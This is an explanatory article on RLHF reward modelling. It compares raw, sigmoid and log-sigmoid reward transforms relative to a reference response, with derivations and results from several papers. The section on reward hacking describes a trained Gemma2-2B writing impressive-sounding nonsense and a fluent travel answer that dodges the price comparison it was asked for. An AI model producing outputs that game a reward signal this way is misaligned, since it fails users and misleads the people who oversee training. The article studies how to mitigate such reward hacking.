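# Sigmoid and log-sigmoid transforms of reward scores relative to a reference response

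## Why is a raw reward model score hard to use as a training target?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains language models on people's judgements of their output. People compare pairs of responses, a second network called the reward model learns to predict which response they would pick, and the language model is then trained to produce responses that the reward model scores highly. The score only approximates quality, so a language model trained on it for long enough can produce text that scores well but reads badly. Sigmoid and log-sigmoid transforms are one remedy. They leave the reward model unchanged but replace its score in training with a function that flattens as a response scores further above a reference response to the same prompt. Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024) derived the log-sigmoid version in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language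 Models*, and Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) proposed the plain sigmoid in *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*. Most of the evidence for either transform comes from these two papers, both of which used small models.

### From comparisons to a score

The usual procedure follows InstructGPT, the version of GPT-3 that OpenAI trained to follow instructions. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes three steps. First, contractors wrote example answers, and the team fine-tuned GPT-3 to imitate them, using about 13,000 prompts. Second, the contractors ranked several outputs for each of about 33,000 prompts, and the team trained the reward model on those rankings. Third, the language model answered 31,000 prompts that had no human labels, the reward model scored each answer, and a reinforcement learning algorithm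 adjusted the language model towards higher-scoring answers. Contractors preferred the output of the resulting 1.3-billion-parameter model to that of the original GPT-3, which was more than a hundred times larger.

The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025; current version September 2026) treats RLHF as one part of a longer training process, which now also includes instruction tuning and reinforcement learning on tasks whose answers a program can check. RLHF mostly covers style and preferences that are hard to quantify. No program can check whether an answer is well suited to the person who asked, so this part of training has to rely on the learned score instead.

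The first, supervised step produces the starting model, π₀. (Papers often call it the reference model, which is easy to confuse with the reference response used in the transforms.) The reward model is usually also a language model, but its final layer outputs a single number, r(x, y), for a prompt x and a response y.

That number gets its meaning from the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. The probability that a judge prefers y to y′ depends on the gap between their scores:

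p(y beats y′) = σ(r(x, y) − r(x, y′)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

Under the sigmoid function σ, two responses with equal scores each have a 50% probability of being chosen. A lead of one point raises the higher-scoring response's probability to 73%, two points to 88% and four points to 98%. Training adjusts the reward model's parameters to make the recorded choices as likely as possible, which is equivalent to minimising the average of −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)) over all pairs.

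Nothing in this procedure fixes the level of the scores. Take any function C(x) of the prompt alone and add it to every score, so that r′(x, y) = r(x, y) + C(x). Then

r′(x, y) − r′(x, y′) = r(x, y) + C(x) − r(x, y′) − C(x)
= r(x, y) − r(x, y′).

A reward model that gives two responses scores of 3 and 1 predicts the same preference probabilities, and has the same loss, as one that gives them 103 and 101. Only score differences between responses to the same prompt are meaningful. If a response to a question about tax scores 5 and a response to a request for a poem scores 2, we can't tell from those scores which is better for its prompt. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) claims only that these reward models can approximate the true reward up to an additive constant. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) notes that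 earlier projects normalised the scores to an average of zero. This sets the level by convention, because the comparisons don't determine it.

The size of a difference between scores has a fixed meaning. The sigmoid has no adjustable scale, so a one-point difference in score is always one unit of log-odds. This makes the raw score look like a reasonable quantity to maximise.

Wang and colleagues point out that any non-linear transformation of the score is sensitive to the free constant, C(x). For example, if an engineer caps all scores at 5, a pair at 3 and 1 keeps its gap, but the equivalent pair at 103 and 101 becomes tied at 5. The sigmoid and log-sigmoid transforms avoid this problem by first subtracting the score of a reference response to the same prompt, which cancels C(x) and gives the centred score, z.

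### What training maximises

Let u(x, y) be the reward that training actually uses. In ordinary RLHF u is simply r. The objective, averaged over prompts, is

E[u(x, y)] − β · KL(π(·|x) ‖ π₀(·|x)),

where the expectation runs over responses from π, the language model in training. The KL divergence is the average of log(π(y|x)/π₀(y|x)) over those same responses. It is zero when the two models agree, and it grows when π puts a lot of probability on text that the starting model would hardly ever write. The KL weight β sets the price of such drift. Rafailov and colleagues give two reasons for paying it: the reward model is accurate only for text like the text it learned from, and without a penalty the language model may lose its variety and settle on a single high-scoring answer. According to Lambert, most RLHF implementations still used some form of this penalty in 2026.

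The best possible π has a closed form:

π⋆(y|x) = π₀(y|x) · exp(u(x, y)/β) / Z(x),

where Z(x) is whatever constant makes the probabilities for that prompt add up to one. *Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation* (2026) has a short proof. Fix a prompt and write f(y) for π₀(y|x) · exp(u(x, y)/β), so that Z is the sum of f over all responses. Moving u inside the logarithm turns the objective into −β Σ π(y|x) log(π(y|x)/f(y)), which equals −β · KL(π ‖ f/Z) + β log Z. The last term does not depend on π. The KL term is never negative and vanishes only when π equals f/Z, so f/Z is the unique optimum. The result is older than language models: *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026) traces it to work in control theory by Todorov and Kappen in the 2000s, and the distribution itself is the Boltzmann distribution of statistical physics.

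For two responses to the same prompt, Z(x) cancels and leaves

π⋆(y|x)/π⋆(y′|x) = π₀(y|x)/π₀(y′|x) · exp((u(x, y) − u(x, y′))/β).

If u is the raw score, C(x) cancels here too, so the arbitrary level of the scores doesn't affect the optimum. The exponential is a bigger concern, because each extra point multiplies the odds of a response by the same factor, however high the score already is. With β = 1, a lead of two points multiplies the odds by about 7, and a lead of eight points multiplies them by almost 3,000. Going from 6 to 8 has the same effect as going from −2 to 0, even though the response at 6 may already have been good enough.

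The exponential also magnifies errors in the reward. If the reward model overrates a response by three points, the odds of that response at the optimum are about 20 times what they should be, again with β = 1. The reward model that Fu and colleagues trained for their first set of experiments agreed with the recorded preference on only roughly 70% of held-out pairs, though some of the shortfall is presumably noise in the labels. They also set β to 0.005, at which a lead of one point multiplies the odds by e^200, a number with 87 digits. No training run gets close to such an optimum. With β this small, the formula is best read as the direction in which training pushes, and the result depends heavily on when the engineers stop.

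### How the update works

Nobody can compute π⋆ directly, because Z(x) is a sum over every possible response. Training approaches it by sampling responses and nudging the model.

Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), the algorithm used for InstructGPT and the main one in both transform papers, trains an additional network called the critic. The language model writes a response one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Each token incurs its share of the KL penalty, and the reward u arrives only at the last one. At every token the critic predicts the total reward still to come, and it learns by minimising the squared difference between its prediction and the actual total. The advantage measures how far the outcome exceeds the critic's prediction. The update makes the sampled token more likely if the advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative. PPO also limits how far one batch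 of responses can move the model. Once a token's probability has shifted in the desired direction by more than a set fraction (20% in the experiments of Fu and colleagues), its gradient becomes zero. Raw scores make the critic's predictions harder, because it must account for the arbitrary C(x) of each prompt and any very large scores that appear late in training.

Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which DeepSeek introduced for mathematical reasoning, does not use a critic. The language model writes several responses to the same prompt, and each response's advantage is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. Every token in a response gets the same advantage. Lambert notes that omitting the critic saves the memory needed for a second large network and avoids having to train one, for which researchers have no settled best practice. Subtracting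 the group average also removes C(x). Dividing by the standard deviation rescales the rewards, which complicates the use of any transform that works by shrinking them.

### When the score and the quality part ways

Reward hacking happens when the reward model score rises but real quality stays the same or falls. Fu and colleagues give two examples from Gemma2-2B, an open Google model with about two billion parameters, after PPO training on the raw score.

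In one example, the user is preparing a presentation on VLSI (the design of chips with very many transistors) in aerospace and defence, and asks for an introduction slide, an overview slide and any other useful content. The model's response contains no slides and no content that the user could put on one. It opens by proposing to "fuse captivating cosmic threads VELCRO-ing silicon's sacred architectural realm" with aeronautical nebulae, and continues with similar strings of impressive, vaguely technical words.

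In the other, the user asks how the price of a trip to the Caribbean compares with that of a trip to Las Vegas. The model agrees to help, then describes the Caribbean's beaches, snorkelling, spas and horseback riding at length without ever comparing prices. This second failure seems more troubling for anyone monitoring a training run. The aerospace text is obviously broken, but the travel answer is fluent and on topic, so a reader who skims it without checking the question might well accept it.

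In 2022, Bai and colleagues at Anthropic ran an experiment, recounted by Lambert, that illustrates how over-optimisation develops. They split a set of human preferences in half, trained a reward model on each half, and trained a language model against only the first reward model. Both scores rose together at first, but after about 150,000 training samples, further gains on the first reward model stopped carrying over to the second. Both had learned from the same kind of data, so the later gains must have come largely from quirks of the first. Lambert concludes that RLHF can never fully get rid of over-optimisation, because its reward is a learned model and not a full description of what people want.

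A larger β strengthens the penalty, which Lambert notes reduces over-optimisation at a given distance from the starting model, though training may take longer to get there. But β divides every difference in score by the same amount, so a larger β slows improvement on bad responses as much as on those that already score suspiciously well. If the reward model is least reliable at high scores, it would make more sense to discount only those.

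Applying an increasing function to the reward model score r is compatible with the preference data, because it leaves the ranking of responses to each prompt unchanged. The choice of function therefore does not affect which of several finished responses scores highest, and *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* argues that knowing the reward only up to such a function is sufficient for picking the best one.

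The choice matters a great deal in training. Suppose three responses are equally likely under the starting model and have scores of −2, 2 and 6, and let β = 1. Maximising the raw score gives the top response 98% of the probability and the middle one less than 2%. If we instead use an increasing function that keeps −2 and 2 the same but reduces 6 to 2.1, the order doesn't change, but the top response gets 52%, the middle one 47%, and the worst still less than 1%. If the top response deserves its 6, the flattened version gives up some quality. If it is something like the aerospace text, training on the raw score produces a model that writes nonsense 98% of the time. The ranking is the same in both cases, so it can't determine which increasing function of r training should maximise, which is the question Wang and colleagues raise at the start of their paper.

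## What do the log-sigmoid and the sigmoid each aim at?

The recorded preferences don't determine which increasing function of the score to maximise, so an engineer first has to decide what the trained model should be like. Wang and colleagues want a model that samples from the responses the starting model might have given, restricted to the good ones. Fu and colleagues reward a model for its probability of beating a reference response. These goals have different optimal models, although they sound similar and both lead to a formula containing σ(z).

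### The log-sigmoid as a filter

Suppose an engineer wants a chatbot that never swears. She samples from the starting model and discards every response that contains a swear word. Swearing now has probability zero, and the remaining responses keep their relative odds. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) use a similar example in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*. They interpret RLHF with a KL penalty as Bayesian updating, in which the starting model is the prior, exp(r/β) is the weight of evidence for each response, and the optimum π⋆ is the posterior.

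Wang and colleagues apply this idea to quality, on which judges can disagree. Let G equal 1 if a judge would call response y good and 0 otherwise, so that each response has some probability p(G = 1|x, y) of passing. By Bayes' rule, the responses that pass have the distribution

p(y|x, G = 1) = π₀(y|x) · p(G = 1|x, y) / p(G = 1|x).

The denominator is the same for every response to a given prompt. Filtering therefore amounts to reweighting the starting model by each response's chance of passing. Wang and colleagues add an exponent to control how strict the filter is, which gives their target:

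π_target(y|x) ∝ π₀(y|x) · p(G = 1|x, y)^(1/β).

With β = 1, this is the plain filtered distribution. With β = 1/2, it is the distribution the engineer would get by keeping only the responses that two independent judges both approve. With β = 0.005, the value Fu and colleagues use for the plain sigmoid, 200 independent judges would all have to approve a response for her to keep it.

The next step is to find the reward that makes training produce this target. The optimum of the KL-regularised objective is proportional to π₀(y|x) · exp(u(x, y)/β), so the two distributions match if

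exp(u(x, y)/β) = p(G = 1|x, y)^(1/β),

which gives u(x, y) = log p(G = 1|x, y).

The KL weight cancels, so the same reward works at every level of strictness.

We still need to get p(G = 1|x, y) from a reward model. This would be easy if contractors had labelled single responses as good or bad. A reward model trained on such labels, with the usual loss for yes-or-no predictions, would output a score for which σ(r(x, y)) is the probability of a "good" label. A score of zero would mean a 50% chance of a "good" label on every prompt, because the labels fix the absolute level of the scores. The correct training reward would then be log σ(r), with no reference response.

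Pairwise comparisons don't contain this information. A judge's choice of one response over another can look the same in the data whether both responses are excellent or both are terrible. Because the level of a pairwise reward model's scores is arbitrary, log σ(r) would be arbitrary too.

Wang and colleagues solve this by defining "good" as a comparison too. A response is good if a judge would prefer it to a chosen reference response, y_ref. The Bradley-Terry model then supplies the missing probability:

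p(G = 1|x, y) = σ(r(x, y) − r(x, y_ref)) = σ(z),

and the training reward becomes

u(x, y) = log σ(z).

They prove in Theorem 1 that the log-sigmoid transform produces the target distribution if "good" means preferred to the reference response, the Bradley-Terry model holds, and training maximises the KL-regularised objective. For harmlessness, they suggest a canned reference response such as "I am unable to answer that question", which any acceptable answer should at least match.

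The logarithm also lets us combine several reward models. If one scores helpfulness and another harmlessness, log σ(z₁) + log σ(z₂) = log(σ(z₁) · σ(z₂)), which is the log-probability that a response is good on both counts if the two verdicts are independent given the prompt and response. Wang and colleagues compare a response with a 90% chance of passing on each count to one with chances of 45% and 99%. Both have the same total raw score, but the first has an 81% chance of passing on both counts and the second only 45%. Independence could fail if, for example, a judge who finds an answer helpful becomes more lenient about its risks.

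### What the derivation takes for granted

Among other conditions, Theorem 1 assumes the Bradley-Terry model, which is a strong assumption. Zhang and Ranganath (2025) point out in *Preference learning made easy* that, under this model, if judges prefer A to B 60% of the time and B to C 70% of the time, they must prefer A to C about 78% of the time. Real judges may not be so consistent.

Zhang and Ranganath also have some evidence on how well the Bradley-Terry model fits. They used the same labels to train an ordinary reward model, which scores each response separately, and a judge model, which takes both responses together as input and so doesn't have to obey Bradley-Terry. On conversations from OpenAssistant, a dataset that ranks all the responses to a prompt in a single order, the reward model was slightly more accurate (82.8% against 80.5%). On Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness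 data, which Wang and colleagues used for their experiments, the judge model was better (85.2% against 81.4%). The labels came from another model, so this gap is only indirect evidence about people, but it suggests that σ(z) is not quite the true win probability on the Anthropic data.

The theorem also requires the reward model to have learned the right scores. Otherwise σ(z) is just the reward model's estimate of the win probability, and training selects for responses that the reward model estimates are likely to win. Fu and colleagues found that this estimate matched an outside judge's verdicts less closely when it was above about 0.8.

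This condition limits how far the theorem supports the claim that the log-sigmoid reduces reward hacking, because hacking requires a flawed reward model and the guarantee holds only when the reward model is right. The claim has to rest instead on the curve flattening at high scores, where Wang and colleagues doubt that a reward model can reliably tell responses apart. That argument is plausible, but the derivation from "good" responses doesn't establish it.

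Finally, training has to reach the optimum. Korbak and colleagues treat choosing a target distribution and approximating it as separate steps, either of which can fail on its own. Zhang and Ranganath found a large failure in the second step. After they trained the open model Pythia-2.8b with PPO on raw scores, its win rate over the starting model was well below the rate that theory predicted for the optimum. Replacing the learned reward model with the model that had produced the labels removed any error in the reward, but the results got worse. An argument about optimal distributions may therefore be a poor guide to what a real training run produces.

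### The sigmoid as a win rate

Fu and colleagues came to the plain sigmoid from the practical side. They wanted a bounded reward, so that the critic would have an easier quantity to predict, and one that rises quickly at first and then levels off. The sigmoid of the centred score has both properties. It also has a simple interpretation, since

σ(z) = σ(r(x, y) − r(x, y_ref))

is the reward model's own probability that a judge would prefer y to the reference response. They therefore call the method Preference as Reward (PAR). Averaged over prompts and responses, this reward is the win rate that the reward model predicts against the reference responses, so training maximises that win rate minus the KL penalty.

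A single reference response may be unusually good or bad. The full definition therefore averages over M of them:

u(x, y) = (1/M) · Σₘ σ(r(x, y) − r(x, y_refᵐ)).

This is the probability that y beats a reference response picked at random from the M available. Averaging the reference scores before applying the sigmoid would give a different reward. For example, if two reference responses have scores of 0 and 8, a response with a score of 6 almost certainly beats the first and usually loses to the second, so its reward is about 0.56. Averaging the reference scores first would give it a lead of 2 and a reward of 0.88. Fu and colleagues sample the reference responses from the starting model and use ten per prompt by default. As M grows, u approaches the average probability that y beats a response from the starting model.

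Putting the sigmoid into the general formula for the optimum gives, for one reference response,

π⋆(y|x) = π₀(y|x) · exp(σ(z)/β) / Z(x).

Wang and colleagues' target has σ(z)^(1/β) where this formula has exp(σ(z)/β), so training on the sigmoid corresponds to a different filter from one that selects responses that beat the reference. Multiplying every weight by the constant exp(−1/β) changes nothing after normalisation, and it turns exp(σ(z)/β) into [exp(σ(z) − 1)]^(1/β). The expression in brackets lies between 0 and 1, so it can serve as the probability of passing the filter. A response that always beats the reference passes 100% of the time, one that ties with it passes 61% of the time, and one that always loses passes 37% of the time. Under the log-sigmoid, the figures are 100%, 50% and 0%.

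So for the same β, the sigmoid lowers the probability of bad responses much less than the log-sigmoid does. It can multiply the odds between two responses by at most e^(1/β), however large the difference in their scores. Lowering β partly makes up for this, but it strengthens every distinction, including those between responses that are already good.

The two rewards also differ when averaged over several prompts. Suppose one model has a 90% chance of beating the reference on one prompt and a 10% chance on another, while a second model has a 50% chance on each. The average sigmoid reward is 0.5 for both models, since each can expect to win on one of the two prompts. The average log-sigmoid reward is −1.20 for the first model and −0.69 for the second. Adding log-probabilities over prompts gives the log of the probability of winning on all of them, which is 9% for the first model and 25% for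 the second. This gives an engineer a reason to use the log-sigmoid if the main aim is to avoid bad answers, and the sigmoid if the aim is to maximize total wins. Lambert draws the same distinction for training reward models, where maximum likelihood averages the log-probability rather than the probability.

If the reward model decides which response wins, the sigmoid's optimum has the highest win rate against the chosen reference responses of any model with the same KL divergence from the starting model. A model with the same KL divergence and a higher predicted win rate would have a higher objective value than the optimum, which is impossible.

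*BoNBoN Alignment for Large Language Models and the Sweetness of Best-of-n Sampling* (2024) has an exact formula for an idealised case, in which the comparison response comes from the starting model and the higher-scoring response always wins. Writing c for 1/β, the best attainable win rate is

((c − 1)e^c + 1) / (c(e^c − 1)),

whatever the prompt. With β = 0.2 this is about 81%, at a KL divergence of only 0.65. The paper also shows that the much simpler method of sampling n responses and keeping the one with the highest score does almost as well at the same distance. Neither result guards against a faulty reward model, because a nonsensical response that the reward model overrates counts as a win.

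### One objective with three choices of function

Both transforms belong to a family that Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024), in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, set out. Azar and colleagues posted the paper in October 2023, and Wang and colleagues cite that version. Its general objective is

E[Ψ(p(y beats y′))] − β · KL(π ‖ π₀),

where y comes from the model in training, y′ comes from a fixed source of comparison responses, μ, and Ψ is any function that never decreases. The choice of Ψ determines how much reward a given win probability earns.

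| Ψ(q) | Training reward with one reference response | Range |
|---|---|---|
| log(q/(1 − q)), the log-odds | z, equivalent to the raw score | unbounded in both directions |
| q, the identity | σ(z) | 0 to 1 |
| log q | log σ(z) | no lower limit, at most 0 |

The log-odds function is the inverse of the sigmoid, so under Bradley-Terry it turns a win probability back into the score difference r(y) − r(y′). Averaging over y′ leaves r(y) minus a constant that depends only on the prompt and doesn't affect the optimum. Ordinary RLHF on raw scores therefore already maximises a function of the win probability, the log-odds, which grows without limit as the probability approaches 100%.

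The choice of Ψ matters because of the KL penalty. Zhang and Ranganath prove that without the penalty, every strictly increasing Ψ has the same optimum if Bradley-Terry holds. For a single prompt, a higher score raises the win probability against every possible opponent, so the highest-scoring response is optimal for every such Ψ. With the penalty, Ψ determines how much drift from the starting model each improvement is worth.

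Azar and colleagues recommend the identity. They note that ordinary reinforcement learning could maximise the resulting objective, with the average win probability as the reward, but they decide against it because training a reward model and running reinforcement learning both take substantial resources. Their own method, identity preference optimisation (IPO), fits the language model directly to a dataset of preference pairs. PAR uses the reinforcement learning approach they decided against, with win probabilities estimated by a reward model. *Explicit Preference Optimization* (2025) writes IPO's implied reward as the average probability of beating the starting model, when the comparison responses come from that model. PAR's reward approaches this average as the number of reference responses grows.

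The comparison responses can come from a distribution μ other than the starting model π₀. *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (2024) gives the optimum for any fixed μ as π₀ multiplied by the exponential of the average win probability divided by β. *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (2026) uses the fact that μ and π₀ enter this formula separately. An engineer can therefore change the responses that the trained model is compared against without changing the model that the KL penalty keeps it close to.

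The log-sigmoid fits the family exactly only when each prompt has a single reference response. With several, Ψ(q) = log q gives the average of the log-probabilities of beating each one. Wang and colleagues' derivation instead gives the log of the average probability, if "good" means beating a randomly chosen reference response. The average of the logs is never larger than the log of the average, and it is much smaller when a response loses badly to even one reference response.

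### The argument against an unbounded function

Azar and colleagues object to the log-odds for two reasons. First, they reward a small rise in win probability near 100% as much as a much larger rise around 50%, which is rarely desirable. Second, the KL penalty stops working when preferences are close to certain.

Their example has two responses, y₁ and y₂, and judges who always prefer y₁. The starting model gives each a probability of 50%, and comparison responses come from the same distribution. Bradley-Terry needs an infinite difference in score to produce a win probability of 100%, so the optimum gives y₂ a probability of zero, however large β is. With the identity, y₁ wins 75% of its comparisons on average (it ties with itself half the time) and y₂ wins 25%. The optimal probability of y₁ is then σ(0.5/β), which is 99% for β = 0.1, 62% for β = 1 and close to 50% for a very large β, so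 β still controls how far the model moves.

Small samples easily produce near-certain preferences. If 80% of people would prefer y₁ and a dataset contains three independent verdicts, there is a 51% chance that all three favour y₁. A method that takes the data at face value would then treat the preference as certain and rule out y₂. Azar and colleagues call this overfitting, because training matches an accident of the sample and ignores the starting model.

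They tested the argument on toy problems with three possible responses and no language model. In one, the data were three comparisons that put the responses in a consistent order. They ran IPO and direct preference optimisation (DPO) for 18,000 steps with several values of β. DPO also skips the reward model, but its optimum corresponds to the log-odds. It always ended up giving all the probability to the top response, while IPO stayed closer to the uniform starting distribution when β was larger.

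As Azar and colleagues acknowledge, this is a stronger objection to DPO than to training on a reward model. A reward model doesn't fit every recorded preference perfectly, and engineers often regularise it further, so its scores remain finite and the KL penalty still has some effect. A weaker form of the objection still applies to RLHF, because a high enough score can always outweigh the penalty when Ψ is unbounded.

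Wang and colleagues present their transform partly as a way to bring Azar and colleagues' insight about bounded rewards into standard RLHF. The log-sigmoid is bounded only from above. Its upper limit of zero prevents unlimited rewards at the high end, where reward hacking occurs, but penalties for low scores can still grow without limit. In the two-response example, y₂ never beats y₁, so the logarithm of its win probability is minus infinity and the optimum again gives y₂ zero probability at any β. With a real reward model the penalty would be finite but could be very large. If the reward model badly underrates an unusual but good answer, the log-sigmoid suppresses it almost as strongly as the raw score does, whereas the sigmoid limits the penalty.

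Zhang and Ranganath compared the raw score, the sigmoid and the log-sigmoid. They trained Pythia-2.8b with PPO at four values of β from 0.001 to 1, using one response from the starting model as the reference for each prompt. When a Bradley-Terry reward model supplied the probabilities on Anthropic's data, the win rate over the starting model was 55–70% for the raw score, 52–70% for the sigmoid and 34–49% for the log-sigmoid, so the log-sigmoid made the model worse at every β. On the OpenAssistant data, the win rate was 58–67% for the raw score, 50–62% for the sigmoid and 55–63% for the log-sigmoid, which was slightly ahead of the sigmoid at every β.

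Zhang and Ranganath found no function that was consistently best across all their settings, including those that replaced the reward model with a judge model. The final training loss predicted the win rate much better than the choice of function did. The results also varied in ways that a difference in goals can't explain. With the judge model and the log-odds on Anthropic's data, the win rate was 69% at the smallest β, 42% and 49% at the next two, and 69% again at the largest. The log-sigmoid's poor results on that dataset are hard to dismiss, but they come from experiments with a randomly sampled reference response, while Wang and colleagues chose a more demanding standard for helpfulness.

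## How fast do returns diminish, and what does the transform leave unchanged?

The slope of a transform is the extra training reward that a response earns for one more point of score. For the raw score the slope is 1 everywhere. The sigmoid's slope is

d/dz σ(z) = σ(z)(1 − σ(z)),

and dividing this by σ(z), as the chain rule requires, gives the slope of the log-sigmoid:

d/dz log σ(z) = 1 − σ(z).

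| Centred score, z | Predicted chance of beating the reference | Slope of the log-sigmoid | Slope of the sigmoid |
|---|---|---|---|
| −4 | 1.8% | 0.98 | 0.018 |
| −2 | 12% | 0.88 | 0.105 |
| 0 | 50% | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 88% | 0.12 | 0.105 |
| 4 | 98.2% | 0.018 | 0.018 |

Well above the reference response's score, the sigmoid and log-sigmoid curves have nearly the same shape. Each additional point of score divides both slopes by about 2.7, and a response that is already four points ahead can gain at most about 0.018 more reward under either transform.

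Below the reference response, the two transforms are very different. Wang and colleagues describe the log-sigmoid as "linear below the reference value, and rapidly diminishing above it". At z = −4 it is −4.02, almost the same as the centred score, and improving a bad response raises the reward nearly as much as it would under the raw score. The sigmoid's slope is symmetrical around the reference, so a small improvement adds as little to the reward for a response four points below it as for one four points above. Because the reference responses of Fu and colleagues come from the starting model, most centred scores are near zero at first. The sigmoid is steepest there and nearly a straight line, so early training resembles training on a quarter of the raw score.

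We can also measure the slopes against the win probability, q = σ(z), instead of the score. The slope is then 1/(q(1 − q)) for the raw score, 1/q for the log-sigmoid and 1 for the sigmoid. These slopes are 4, 2 and 1 at q = 50%, and 101, 1.01 and 1 at q = 99%. The raw score is the log-odds of q, so its slope of 101 quantifies the objection of Azar and colleagues to the log-odds. The sigmoid rewards going from 98% to 99% as much as going from 50% to 51%. It flattens at high scores only because each extra point of score adds less probability. The log-sigmoid is steepest when the response is likely to lose, with a slope of 10 at q = 10%.

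### A very good response and a slightly better one

Wang and colleagues illustrate the discount with two responses that beat the reference with probabilities of 0.99 and 0.999, which correspond to centred scores of about 4.6 and 6.9. At the optimum, training multiplies the odds of the second response against the first by exp((u₂ − u₁)/β), where u₁ and u₂ are their training rewards. Wang and colleagues give the results for the raw score and the log-sigmoid at β = 1. The other figures below are calculated from the same formula, and the second column uses the KL weight from Fu and colleagues' first set of experiments.

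| Training reward | β = 1 | β = 0.005 |
|---|---|---|
| Raw score | 10.1 | about 6 × 10²⁰⁰ |
| Log-sigmoid | 1.01 | 6.11 |
| Sigmoid | 1.01 | 6.05 |

If the reference response is already good, a person would see little difference between these two responses, and a tenfold shift in the odds would mostly reflect noise in the reward model.

The second column shows how much the results depend on the penalty. A factor of six is negligible beside 10²⁰⁰, but it isn't far below the tenfold shift that made the raw score look unreasonable at β = 1. For large z, both slopes are close to e^(−z), and dividing by β gives e^(−(z − log(1/β))). A weaker penalty moves the flat part of the curve to the right by log(1/β), which is 5.3 points when β = 0.005. Within about 5.3 points of the reference response, an extra point of score changes the odds by more than it would under the raw score with β = 1.

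Lowering β doesn't change the relative size of the incentives, so improving a mediocre response still matters far more than perfecting a good one. This holds even with the sigmoid at β = 0.005, where the optimum favours a response with a 99% win probability over one with 50% by a factor of e⁹⁸.

Wang and colleagues used stronger penalties than Fu and colleagues. Their published settings imply values of β between about 0.02 and 0.14 for the log-sigmoid on helpfulness, which give a factor between 1.07 and 1.56 in the example. For the raw score they used 0.09 to 0.29, which gives a factor of at least 3,300. They chose a smaller β for the transformed reward so that both sets of models would end up the same distance from the starting model, since a saturated reward does little to push a model further away. Comparing the two rewards at the same β therefore exaggerates the practical difference,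 but in this example a large difference remains after the adjustment.

The curves also flatten too gradually to remove the incentive to raise scores where the reward model is least reliable. At a predicted win probability of 0.8, where Fu and colleagues saw the predictions start to go wrong, z is 1.4 and the slope is still 0.20 for the log-sigmoid and 0.16 for the sigmoid. Moving from 80% to near certainty adds a fifth of the sigmoid's maximum reward, which at β = 0.005 is enough to multiply the odds by almost e⁴⁰.

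### What an increasing function cannot change

Both transforms increase with the score, as does an average of sigmoids over several reference responses, so all three preserve any mistakes in the ranking. Suppose the reward model gives the aerospace nonsense a centred score of 6 and a usable set of slides a score of 2. With β = 1, the raw score multiplies the odds of the nonsense over the slides by 55, the log-sigmoid by 1.13 and the sigmoid by 1.12. No increasing function can bring this factor below 1, but flattening brings it closer to 1, so the output depends more on the starting model, which would hardly ever write the nonsense.

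For the same reason, neither transform affects best-of-n sampling, which returns the highest-scoring of n responses, as long as it uses a single reward model. Sessa, Dadashi and colleagues (2024), in *BOND*, derive the distribution that this procedure samples from. If repeated responses are rare enough to ignore, the probability of returning y is proportional to

π₀(y|x) · F(y)^(n−1),

where F(y) is the chance that a fresh response from the starting model scores no higher than y. The scores enter only through their ranks. Matching this expression to the formula for π⋆ shows that best-of-n is the optimum of ordinary KL-regularised training with log F(y) as the reward and β = 1/(n − 1). *Variational Best-of-N Alignment* (2024) trains a model to imitate best-of-n and notes that its objective has the same invariance, so transforming the scores first would make no difference to that kind of training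 either.

The reward log F(y) closely resembles the log-sigmoid, since both are the logarithm of the probability that a response does at least as well as a comparison response. But F(y) depends only on which score is higher, while σ(z) also depends on the size of the gap. Sessa and colleagues conjecture that the rank-based reward is more robust to reward hacking than the raw score, partly because ranks ignore the scale of the scores and because the logarithm puts most of the weight on avoiding bad responses. The second reason would also apply to the log-sigmoid.

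Best-of-n is still vulnerable to a reward model that ranks responses wrongly, even though it ignores the scale of the scores. In *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens*, Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues (2025) cite several earlier results in which sampling more responses made over-optimisation worse. They study a softer version that picks one of the n responses with probability proportional to exp(r/β), and find that this smoothing helps most when the reward model is poor. A transform affects the soft version because the size of each score matters. With β = 1 and only the two responses from Wang and colleagues' example in the sample, the soft version picks the slightly better one 91% of the time using raw scores and 50.2% of the time using log-sigmoid scores.

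The transform can also change the choice when engineers add the scores from two reward models. In Wang and colleagues' example with helpfulness and harmlessness, a balanced response and a lopsided one tie on total raw score. If the lopsided response scored slightly higher on harmlessness, best-of-n would return it under the raw total but would still return the balanced one under the sum of log-sigmoids. Each transform preserves the order of its own scores, but not necessarily the order of their sums. Wang and colleagues ran best-of-n experiments partly because best-of-n involves no training, which separates the effect of the reward from any difficulty in optimising it.

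### Where the drift goes

A transform does change how far the model moves on each prompt. Suppose the starting model is equally likely to write either of two responses to a prompt. On one prompt both are poor, with centred scores of −3 and −1, and on another both are good, with scores of 3 and 5. With β = 1, the optimum gives the better response these probabilities:

| Training reward | Prompt with poor responses | Prompt with good responses |
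|---|---|---|
| Raw score | 88% | 88% |
| Log-sigmoid | 85% | 51% |
| Sigmoid | 56% | 51% |

The raw score gives a KL divergence of 0.33 on each prompt. The log-sigmoid gives 0.27 on the first and 0.0002 on the second, so nearly all the drift occurs on the prompt where the responses are poor. The sigmoid moves the model much less on both prompts at this β. In practice, one network answers every prompt and each update combines a batch of prompts, so those on the steep part of the curve have more influence on the network's parameters. Wang and colleagues expected this to produce fewer very low and very high scores, and measured the score distributions of trained models to check.

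The transforms also limit how much a rare response can gain from an extreme score. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) points out that a few responses with extremely high rewards can dominate the exponential average that determines how training on the raw score shifts a model's behaviour. Suppose one response in a thousand scores ten points above the reference and all the others tie with it. With β = 1, the raw score raises that response's share from 0.1% to 96%, while the log-sigmoid raises it to 0.2% and the sigmoid to 0.16%. With β = 0.005, however, its share rises to almost 100% under all three rewards.

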